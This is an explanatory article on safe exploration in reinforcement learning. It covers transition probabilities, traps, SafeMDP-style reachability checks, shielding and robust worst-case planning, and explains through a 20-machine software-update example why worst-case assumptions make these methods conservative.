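# What safe-exploration methods assume about transition probabilities, and why worst-case assumptions make them conservative

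## What is safe exploration, and what are transition probabilities?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a system behaves by acting on it, without causing irreversible damage. It comes up mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. An agent with no prior knowledge of the system has to try new actions, because one of them may be the best available. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but a bad action by a robot helicopter can cause a crash that leaves it unable to use what it learned.

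*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem with two actions, called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. It therefore risks permanently low reward whether it tries an unknown action or avoids it. No learning rule can guarantee a good result in this problem without some further assumption.

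Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error, so an algorithm can try every behaviour and make up the losses later. Some work assumes that someone occasionally resets the agent. Other work scores the agent only against what was still achievable from the state it reached, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad gets a perfect score.

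### States, actions and the 20 machines

The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, one of which is the starting state; a set of actions; and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. These are the transition probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state or the whole history so far.

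For example, an operator might manage 20 machines that all run an old version of some software. The operator can install an update on each machine. On machine i, the update works with probability 1 − p_i and permanently breaks the machine with probability p_i, but the operator does not know p_1 to p_20. A working update can be rolled back without risk. Each machine is old, updated or broken, and a state of the whole system lists the condition of all 20 machines, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, states. "Install the update on every machine in turn" and "go on to the next machine only while none has broken" are both policies.

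An MDP's transition graph has an arrow from one state to another wherever some action makes that move possible, but it omits the probabilities. For a single machine, the graph has an arrow from old to updated, one back, and, if p_i is above zero, one from old to broken. That last arrow is the same whether p_i is one half or one in a billion. An operator may not know the graph or the probabilities. Badings and colleagues describe models built for this case, which are finite collections of candidate MDPs that share their states and actions but may differ in which transitions exist. An operator who cannot rule out either p_i = 0 or p_i > 0 has two candidate graphs for machine i.

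### Traps and ergodicity

A trap is a state that the agent can never leave, such as a broken machine. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy; informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Others call this property "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for a stricter one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the textbook version, which requires that under each fixed deterministic policy the system settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The looser sense is the relevant one for exploration because it requires only that some way back exists.

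Ordinary exploration guarantees depend on that way back. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives the best-known one. It proves that its algorithm's regret, the reward lost over T steps compared with the best policy, grows no faster than D·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the diameter, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the agent does about as well as if it had known the probabilities from the start.

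D is in effect the time it takes to recover from the worst place exploration can lead to. A single trap makes D infinite, and the bound then no longer limits the loss. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) takes this failure as its starting point.

A better algorithm would not avoid this problem. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) proves that an agent with only one run can keep revisiting every state only if the transition graph has a path from each state to every other, because the run itself would trace out all those paths. Once machine 7 breaks, the agent can never again reach two thirds of the 3.5 billion states.

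Exploration methods that ignore traps may even steer the agent towards them. Many add a bonus to whatever the agent knows little about. R-MAX, which Moldovan and Abbeel use as their example, adds the largest reward available anywhere in the system to every poorly known transition. On the 20 machines, such a bonus would favour installing the update everywhere, because nobody yet knows what it does. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration.

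Traps also make averages misleading. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe detour takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, so the direct route looks better when single trips are compared. But a robot on the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

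### Three meanings of "safe"

In the strictest sense, safe exploration means that the agent stays within its limits at every step with probability one. By this standard, the operator can update machine i only if p_i is exactly zero.

A second meaning allows a small chance of harm over the whole run. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write this as a joint chance constraint, which requires that the probability of the agent entering an unsafe state at any time during the run not exceed a threshold. This threshold is the risk budget, the largest total probability of damage the operator accepts. It covers everything the operator does. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking its machine, independently of the others, the chance that 20 updates break at least one machine is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

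Under the third meaning, the agent may cause harm as long as the expected total, such as the number of broken machines, stays below a set limit. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, class this with soft constraints, the weakest of their three safety levels, which encourage safe behaviour without ensuring it.

The second and third meanings are easy to confuse, but they can allow different plans. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a tight enough limit on the average also limits the chance. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a suitably chosen cost, but add that the two formulations are still not equivalent. For example, twenty separate updates, each with a 1% chance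 of breaking one machine, break 0.2 machines on average. So does a single change to a shared server with a 1% chance of breaking all 20. A limit of 0.2 on the average allows both plans. A 1% limit on the chance of any damage rules out the separate updates, which have an 18% chance of breaking at least one machine, but allows the shared change, which could break all 20.

An average limit also allows wide variation from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit in a tiny MDP where each move left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move right ends the run. Under a firm limit of 5 units, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage every time. Under an average limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so about one run in six ends with no damage and about one in six ends with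 10 units or more.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning nonetheless uses soft constraints, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They are attractive mainly because they need no explicit model of the system, since the agent learns what is safe from experience. Where there are traps, learning this way includes breaking machines.

### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain probabilities

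Badings and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is about the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which is about the facts, here the probability itself. An operator who knows that p_7 is 0.02 still has aleatoric uncertainty, because machine 7 may or may not survive its update. An operator who does not know whether p_7 is 0.02 or 0.6 also has epistemic uncertainty. Their example is a self-driving car. The same push on the accelerator does not produce the same speed every time, and further study cannot remove that variation. The engineers may also know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, but they can fix that with a better scale.

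The uncertainty set contains all the transition probabilities consistent with the agent's knowledge and data. Often it is defined by an interval for each probability, and the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to the desired state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to the only other state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. In the worst case, the probability of reaching the desired state is 0.6, because the probability of reaching the other state is at most 0.4. Planning against such a set amounts to a game in which the agent picks the action and an adversary then picks the probabilities from the set. Under this worst-case assumption, an operator who knows nothing about the p_i ends up banning every update.

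Moldovan and Abbeel show that a planner can't judge safety from the average of the possible transition probabilities alone. Suppose a machine hangs, and the operator thinks two explanations are equally likely: either every restart works, or no restart ever will. In the averaged model, each restart works with probability one half, so ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of fixing the machine. The real chance is 50%, however many times the operator tries.

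*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for planners that use only a model's average prediction. It constructs two environments with identical average predictions, but a shortcut can lead into a trap in only one of them. Such a planner behaves the same way in both environments, so it loses time in at least one.

Assumptions determine the initial uncertainty set. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. With no assumptions, each p_i may lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

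### What trials without a failure prove

Data can shrink that interval. Suppose the operator installs the update on one machine n times, rolling it back after each success, and p is the same every time. The probability that nothing breaks is (1 − p)^n. If nothing does break, setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were above this bound, n installs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

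For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for n above 30 to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff also use it, under regulatory requirements, when a side effect has not appeared in any trial.

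| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Rule of thumb, 3/n | Chance that the trials break the machine if p is really 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | not usable | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 299 | just under 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.001 | 0.001 | 95% |

A single success is very little evidence that p is small. Showing that p is below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row, and lowering that bound tenfold takes about ten times as many. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of successes justifies removing the transition to "broken" from the graph.

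The last column shows the main obstacle, which is that every trial on a working machine could break it. Suppose an operator wants to show that a single update fits within a risk budget of 1%. If the true p is 0.001, a tenth of the allowed risk, the 299 trials have a 26% chance of breaking the machine, far over the budget. The trials stay within 1% only if p is below about 1 in 30,000, and an operator who already knew that p was this low would not need to run them.

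Running the trials on a spare machine avoids the damage, but the results may not apply to machine 7. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this problem for tests of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. The harmful event is the agent completing a dangerous task, and a "clean sheet" is a record with no successes. The tests start from prepared states, and their results apply to real use only if success in real use is no more likely, at any point and after any history, than it was in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it. For the operator, 299 clean installations on a spare limit the risk to machine 7 only if p_7 is no higher than the spare's p.

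## How much can an agent explore when it knows the transition probabilities?

An operator who has to learn p_7 by updating machine 7 may break the machine. One family of methods avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already knows where each action leads, though not which places are dangerous. The usual example is a rover on Mars. The command "up" moves it one cell up the map, but nobody knows beforehand how steep the ground there is.

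*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) started this line of work with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The algorithm builds on methods for tuning a device safely, in which the learner can switch directly to any setting it has shown to be safe. But a rover has to travel to each new place and be able to leave it afterward.

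In SafeMDP, every action has a single result, so each transition probability is zero or one, and the agent knows them all. Each state also has a safety value, which the agent can measure only by visiting the state, and the measurements are noisy. The agent must never enter a state whose safety value is below a threshold h.

### How SafeMDP widens its safe set

The agent starts in a small set of states that the operator already knows to be safe. It must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the set. The set can be a single state if some action keeps the agent there. Without this starting set, the agent could not justify even its first action.

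To judge whether an unvisited state is safe, the agent needs a way to relate it to states it has visited. SafeMDP assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited points from nearby measurements, gives a range of plausible safety values for each state, and the agent uses the lower end of that range. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible value at a state s′ in the safe set, and d is the distance from s′ to a new state s, then s passes the safety check when l(s′) − L·d ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold.

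For example, suppose an operator can raise the processor speed of machine 7 in steps, and the machine fails permanently above 90 °C. The operator knows the transitions, because the speed always changes to the chosen setting, but doesn't know the temperature at each speed. If the machine is now at most 72 °C and each step adds at most 5 °C, three more steps are safe because they can bring it to at most 87 °C, but a fourth could bring it to 92 °C. If a measurement at the third step then shows at most 78 °C, two more steps would be safe.

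A state that passes the safety check must also pass two reachability checks:

- **Can the agent get there?** Some action must lead to the new state in one step from the current safe set.
- **Can the agent get back?** There must be a path from the new state to the previous safe set, of any length, that uses only states that have passed the safety check. To find these states, the algorithm starts with the previous safe set, adds every state with an action leading into it, and repeats until there is nothing to add.

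The return check is SafeMDP's version of Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodicity requirement. Their method solves a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP avoids this by checking safety and reachability separately.

To decide where to measure next, the agent considers only "expanders", safe states where a favourable reading could let a new state pass the safety test. It picks the expander it is most uncertain about, takes the shortest safe path there, measures, and recalculates the safe set. It stops when its uncertainty about every expander is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

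### What the completeness theorem covers

Turchetta and colleagues prove two guarantees for SafeMDP that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. First, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. Second, after a finite number of measurements, its safe set includes every state that any algorithm with the same start could clear using measurements accurate to ε, and excludes every state that would fail with perfect measurements. The number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to the size of the region and to 1/ε².

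The set of safely reachable states can still be much smaller than the set of safe states. It excludes a safe plain on the far side of a ravine and a safe valley that the rover can enter but not leave. It also excludes states that are safe by too small a margin. If machine 7 is at 86 °C, the operator can't clear the next speed, even if that speed would in fact raise the temperature by only one degree.

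Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety threshold at 25° to be cautious. The area includes a hill the rover can't climb and a crater it can't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground and stayed out of the crater. The rover soon got stuck when they removed the return check, and when they instead removed the focus on expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the ground.

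These runs were less cautious than the theorem requires because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ranges for the safety values, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. They explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the rover conservative, because each step beyond the known safe set uses up some of the allowed risk.

### Adding rewards and saving computation

SafeMDP maps the safe region without considering reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) added a second phase, in which the agent stops expanding the safe set and collects reward inside it. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, can also stop exploring early. To check whether it should, the agent plans as if every state that might be safe were safe, using high estimates of the reward outside the safe set and low estimates inside. If even this plan stays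 inside the safe set, more exploration isn't worthwhile.

On a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, SNO-MDP with early stopping earned 78% of the reward of an agent that knew everything from the start. It earned 49% without early stopping, and SafeMDP earned 34%. With a looser stopping rule, which weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe, SNO-MDP earned 81% but has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action.

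SafeMDP and SNO-MDP rely on Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian processes with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance of each state. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals, so a new measurement takes the same short time to process no matter how many came before. The agent must still know the transitions and the constant L.

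Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most D·|S|·N steps. |S| is the number of states, N is the number of nearby measurements needed to reduce the error at a state to a chosen level, and D is the longest distance the agent has to travel between two states in its safe set. On an open 20-by-20 grid where every cell is safe, |S| is 400 and D is 38. If N were 10, the limit would be 38 × 400 × 10 = 152,000 steps. In practice exploration ends sooner, because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty about neighbouring cells.

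This D covers only states that have passed the return check, so it stays finite even where there are traps, unlike the diameter in the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues.

Averaging over neighbours also leaves an error that more data can't remove. With the settings Murali and colleagues use, their guarantee allows the final policy to earn up to 0.16 less reward per step than the best safe policy, however long the agent explores.

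An experiment compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain in which one sixth of the cells were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, and SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds. The policy CoLSAFE-MDP learned earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP's. SNO-MDP broke the safety limit once while exploring, and CoLSAFE-MDP never did.

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP identified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. The first number can't be right for the grid they describe, which has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe. The comparison is also uneven, because SNO-MDP's early stopping is designed to skip states that aren't worth visiting. The gain in speed is more convincing, since it follows from the simpler calculation. But CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements, so the gain isn't worthwhile where measuring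 is slower or riskier than computing.

### Random outcomes with a known distribution

A real rover can skid, so the same action can lead to different states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for this randomness but assumes that the agent knows the probability distribution over those states.

This requires a stricter return check. A state passes only if some action has a chance of leading back towards the safe set and no chance of leaving the states that have passed the safety check. The algorithm then removes any state where every such action could lead to a state that failed, and repeats until none are left to remove. An arrival check also requires every state where the agent might land to pass.

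In the grid version, these checks require only the transition graph, which shows the possible outcomes but not their exact probabilities. On the 20 machines, they would rule out the update for any p_i above zero, because the graph would include an arrow from old to broken.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight maps where the rover made its intended move 35% of the time and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal neighbours. Their algorithm reached the goal in every trial without entering an unsafe state. A baseline that assumed every move would go as intended entered an unsafe state in 65% of trials.

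Shinde and colleagues' version for continuous spaces keeps the arrival check but drops the return check, so the agent can get stuck. The agent entered unsafe states in 6.8% of runs, compared with 49.8% for the baseline. They attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly tuned estimates of the safety values. The planner's model of the randomness was almost exact, with an assumed variance of 0.1025 and a true variance of 0.1.

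In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far, and the researchers had no true variance to give the planner. With an assumed variance of 0.000175, the arm succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in 3.6%. With 0.0002, it succeeded in 76% and never tipped one too far. Assuming more randomness makes the agent more cautious, so these changes are in the expected direction, but the difference in violations comes from only two trials.

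### How one wrong transition defeats the return check

All these guarantees depend on the transition model being right. A four-cell grid shows what happens when it is wrong. The top row is A and B, and the bottom row is C and D, with a wall between C and D. The rover starts in A. Its model allows moves in both directions between A and B, A and C, and B and D. But there is a ledge between B and D, so the rover can drop from B to D but can't climb back. The command "up" in D leaves it in D. Everything else in the model is correct.

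The safety value is the firmness of the ground, which must be at least 5. Firmness changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. The rover measures at least 8 in A, so the neighboring cells B and C have a firmness of at least 7, and D, two cells away, has at least 6. All four cells pass the safety check.

In the first round, the rover can reach B and C in one move and return to A from either, so the safe set grows to A, B and C. In the second round, it can reach D from B. D passes the return check because, in the model, the action "up" leads from D into the safe set.

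| Cell | Lowest possible firmness | Way in | Way back in the model | Way back in reality | Return check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | from A | to A | to A | correctly approves |
| C | 7 | from A | to A | to A | correctly approves |
| D | 6 | from B | to B | none | wrongly approves |

If D offers the most reward, an algorithm like SNO-MDP will send the rover there in its second phase, and the rover will never get out. The guarantee about safety values still holds, because the ground in D is firm. More measurements of firmness would not have revealed the ledge. The rover can directly test the move out of D only by trying it from D, where it is already trapped.

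The transition model in SafeMDP's Mars test has a similar error. It treats Mars as flat, so every cell seems reachable from every other. When Turchetta and colleagues kept the return check but removed the safety check, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The full algorithm avoided this because it assigned safety values to moves instead of cells, based on the difference in height. Under this method, before entering D in the four-cell grid, the rover would need evidence that it could climb from D to B. This works if heights vary as smoothly as the agent assumes and if steep ground is the only reason a move can fail, so it would not help with a wheel that jams in reverse.

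### Knowing only the safety-relevant part

A second family of methods requires exact knowledge of only part of the system. A shield is a filter that blocks actions whose computed risk exceeds the risk budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to use a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

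When the transition probabilities are known, a shield can allow some risk, unlike the reachability checks above. Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and the operator knows that the update has a 0.4% chance of breaking machine 7, 0.5% for machine 8 and 0.4% for machine 9. The shield allows updating machines 7 and 8, because the total risk is about 0.9%. It blocks adding machine 9, which would raise the total to 1.3%.

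None of this depends on how much faster the update makes each machine. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a shield needs only the "safety dynamics", a smaller MDP that contains just the information relevant to safety.

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) builds this smaller model by describing each state as a list of variables and keeping only those that directly or indirectly affect the cost, which measures harm. States that differ only in the other variables merge into one. For example, suppose each of the 20 machines also has one of ten workload levels, which affects its output but not its chance of breaking. The full model has 30^20 states, about 3.5 × 10^29, but the safety model has only the original 3.5 billion. The operator doesn't need to know how workloads change, but still needs all 20 values of p_i.

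How much smaller the safety model is than the complete model depends on the problem. Of the three test problems that Simão and colleagues use, the safety model has one state instead of three in one and three instead of six in another. In the third, a grid where the agent walks beside a cliff, the method needs the complete transition model, with all 24 states, because both coordinates of the agent's position affect its safety.

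AlwaysSafe defines safety as a limit on the expected cost, the weakest of the three meanings described earlier. It uses two policies. The cautious policy relies only on the safety model and stays within the limit however little the agent knows about the rest of the system, but it may miss rewards because it can't distinguish between states that the safety model merges. The ambitious policy uses every variable and relies on estimated probabilities.

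In the six-state problem, the ambitious policy can exceed the cost limit. The agent first moves at random, with probability p = 0.9, to a state where a costly action earns a reward. Otherwise it reaches a state where a free action earns the same reward. The expected cost may be at most 0.1, so the best policy takes the costly action in 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of its visits to the first of these states. If the agent knows only that p is at least 0.6 and optimistically assumes 0.6, it takes the costly action in 17% of those visits. Its true expected cost is then 0.15, which is 50% over the limit. The cautious policy takes the costly action 10% of the time in either state, so its expected cost stays within the limit for any p.

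AlwaysSafe uses the ambitious policy only if it meets the limit under every set of probabilities consistent with the data. Otherwise it falls back on the cautious one. Its most effective version also keeps tightening the limit until it finds an ambitious policy that passes. Across 100 runs of the six-state problem, only this version reached the best performance without exceeding the limit on expected cost. In the cliff grid, a learner without the safety model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did.

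### Is it reasonable to assume this knowledge?

Simão and colleagues expect the safety model to come from experts. Their examples involve simple physics, such as a robot arm that overheats after too many movements in a row, or a mobile robot whose map marks the stairs. They argue that nobody should deploy a learning agent in a dangerous setting without first understanding the dangers, because an agent without that knowledge would have to explore at random.

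Turchetta and colleagues concede that most systems are not deterministic, but say the unknown safety value can represent uncertainty about the environment. Shinde and colleagues argue that prior knowledge does not have to be accurate, because cautious guesses can keep the agent safe, although they reduce its performance.

A good simulator is another possible source of the transition probabilities, since an agent can try dangerous actions there without causing harm. But Shinde and colleagues note that methods that filter an agent's actions during learning need a fairly accurate simulator. An error in the simulator, like the missing ledge, would carry over to the real system.

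Critics say that the transition probabilities are seldom known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* itself calls the assumption strong, but notes that most shielding methods make it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) says that a complete and accurate model rarely exists, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes much the same point about a model of only the safety-relevant part. Brorholt and Galesloot (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume only that the transition graph is known and estimate the probabilities from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead learns the unknown dynamics with a model that assumes they are smooth.

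It is most plausible to assume known transition probabilities when how an agent moves is separate from what can harm it. For example, engineers can know how a rover steers without knowing the ground ahead of it. For the 20 machines, the transition probabilities also determine the danger, because the danger of an update is that it may lead to "broken". An operator who knew all 20 values of p_i could calculate the risk of every plan before updating any machine, and would have nothing left to learn about safety.

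## Why does assuming the worst probabilities forbid every possibly unsafe update?

An operator who does not know p_1 to p_20 can still bound a plan's risk by assuming the most harmful probabilities in the uncertainty set. A plan that is acceptable under those probabilities is also acceptable under the true ones. But when the operator knows nothing about an update, the most harmful possibility is that it always breaks the machine, so applying it would exceed any risk budget below 100%.

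### The robust Bellman operator

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this calculation with the robust Bellman operator. The operator gives each state s a number β(s), the probability of damage from s onward if the agent acts as safely as it can and the transition probabilities are as bad as they can be. For the 20 machines, a state counts as damaged if at least one machine is broken.

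- In a damaged state, β(s) = 1.
- In every other state, β(s) = min_a max_P Σ P(s′)·β(s′). The minimum is over the actions a, the maximum is over the uncertainty set, and P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.

The sum is the expected β of the next state. A computer can find β by starting with β = 0 in every undamaged state and applying the rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The shield can also use any β that the rule would not raise in any state, because such a β is never below the actual risk.

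In the game against an adversary, the agent picks the action that gives the minimum, and the adversary then picks the transition probabilities that give the maximum. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how the adversary finds the worst case when each probability has its own interval. It gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the worst state, raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next worst.

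For example, suppose an update breaks a machine with probability between 0 and 0.3, changes nothing with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and works with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest values add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. The adversary adds 0.3 to "broken", the most it can, so the worst-case risk is 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to the harmless outcomes.

Because the adversary moves after the agent, it can choose the worst probabilities for each action separately. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions that depend on the same unknown number, where a high value hurts one action and a low value hurts the other. If the adversary sees the action before choosing the number, it can limit the agent to an expected reward of 55. If it must choose the number first, the agent's expected reward is 75.

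### From an unknown probability to a ban

With probability p_7, installing the update on machine 7 leads to "broken", where β is 1. Otherwise it leads to "updated", where β is 0 because the operator can leave the machine alone from then on. The expected β is therefore p_7 × 1 + (1 − p_7) × 0 = p_7, and the worst-case risk of the update is the highest value p_7 might have.

If p_7 may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, that risk is 1 and the shield bans the update. An agent without data starts with this same interval. *Robust Shielding* turns samples into intervals with a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 0 to 1 for an action with no samples. The starting state still has β = 0, so the system as a whole looks perfectly safe, but only because the operator can wait and install nothing.

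The adversary picks the upper end of the interval, so the lower end makes no difference, even if it can't be zero. Suilen and colleagues note that many algorithms for such models require every candidate in the uncertainty set to have the same transition graph, which would rule out p_7 = 0 if any higher value is possible.

When the risk budget is zero, even a very low upper bound on the probability of a violation is too high to allow an update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* covers this case with a shield that uses only which events can follow an action, not how likely they are. Its proof shows that whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some MDP, consistent with everything observed so far, in which a violation has non-zero probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield therefore blocks no more than it must, but that still includes every update that might break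 a machine.

### How many updates fit the risk budget

Suppose the risk budget is 0.05 and the operator knows that no p_i is higher than p. If breakages are independent, the worst-case chance that k updates break at least one machine is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The operator can install k updates as long as that chance is at most 0.05, so k can be at most ln 0.95 / ln(1 − p).

| Highest possible p_i | Worst-case risk of one update | Updates that fit a budget of 0.05 | Worst-case risk of that many |
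|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.049 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | all 20 | 0.020 |

With an upper bound of 0.01, a sixth update would raise the risk to 0.059. With a bound of 0.001, the budget would allow 51 updates, more than the operator needs. To update all 20 machines, the operator must know that every p_i is at most about 0.0026.

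The formula treats breakages as independent. If they might be linked, the operator can add up the individual risks instead, which gives 0.05 for five updates at 0.01 and 0.02 for twenty at 0.001, both still within the risk limit.

*Robust Shielding* enforces the budget at each step. The shield stores how much risk the agent may still take and allows an action only if the worst-case expected budget afterward is no higher than the budget before it. A broken machine counts as a budget of 1. If the operator starts with 0.05 and installs an update with a risk of up to 0.01, the budget v after a success must satisfy 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × v ≤ 0.05, so v is at most 0.0404. The next four successes reduce this limit to 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010. The last amount is too small for a sixth update, which matches the formula.

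A shield that checks each action separately would miss how risk accumulates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that blocks an action only if its probability of a violation exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, this shield would allow every update that has a 0.01 risk of breaking a machine, but after 20 such updates the chance of at least one broken machine would be 18%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that such local shields provide no safety guarantee.

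The same paper proves that a shield for probabilistic safety cannot be both safe and maximally permissive. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe. So a safe shield would still interfere with some safe agents even if the operator knew every probability. The ban on unknown updates is a separate problem caused by the width of the interval.

### Why the ban lasts

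If nothing else is informative about p_7, the operator can narrow its interval only by trying the update on machine 7, which the ban forbids. The interval therefore does not narrow, the worst-case risk stays at 1, and the ban remains in place however long the operator runs the machines.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves a version of this for systems where each action has a single but unknown result. If the agent takes only actions whose results it already knows, its safe set never grows.

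Optimistic methods such as R-MAX overrate unknown actions, so the agent tries them, sees the results and corrects its mistakes. An agent that underrates an unknown action avoids it and never sees the result that would correct the estimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how pessimism reduces overestimates but adds underestimates when an agent learns from a fixed set of records. For the operator, overestimating an update can break a machine, while underestimating it leaves the old software in place.

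A partial ban can also last. If every p_i is at most 0.01, the operator can update five machines, which leaves a budget of 0.001. Rolling the updates back does not restore the budget, because the operator has already taken the risk. Five successful updates also provide no evidence about the other 15 machines, unless the operator may assume that the machines are alike.

### How one unknown machine blocks the others

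Suppose the operator knows that p_1 to p_19 are each at most 0.001 but knows nothing about p_20. If the vendor offers only a single package that updates all 20 machines, its worst-case risk is 1 − 0.999^19 × (1 − p_20). The adversary sets p_20 to 1, which makes the risk 1, so the shield bans the package. The package would be acceptable only if the operator could show that p_20 is below about 0.03. If the operator can choose machine by machine, the first 19 updates together have a worst-case risk of about 0.019, well within the budget, and only machine 20 keeps its old software.

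Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found the same problem in methods that compute a new policy from data and then either adopt it in full or keep the baseline policy they started from. If the data are good for some states and poor for others, the poor data can block the whole change.

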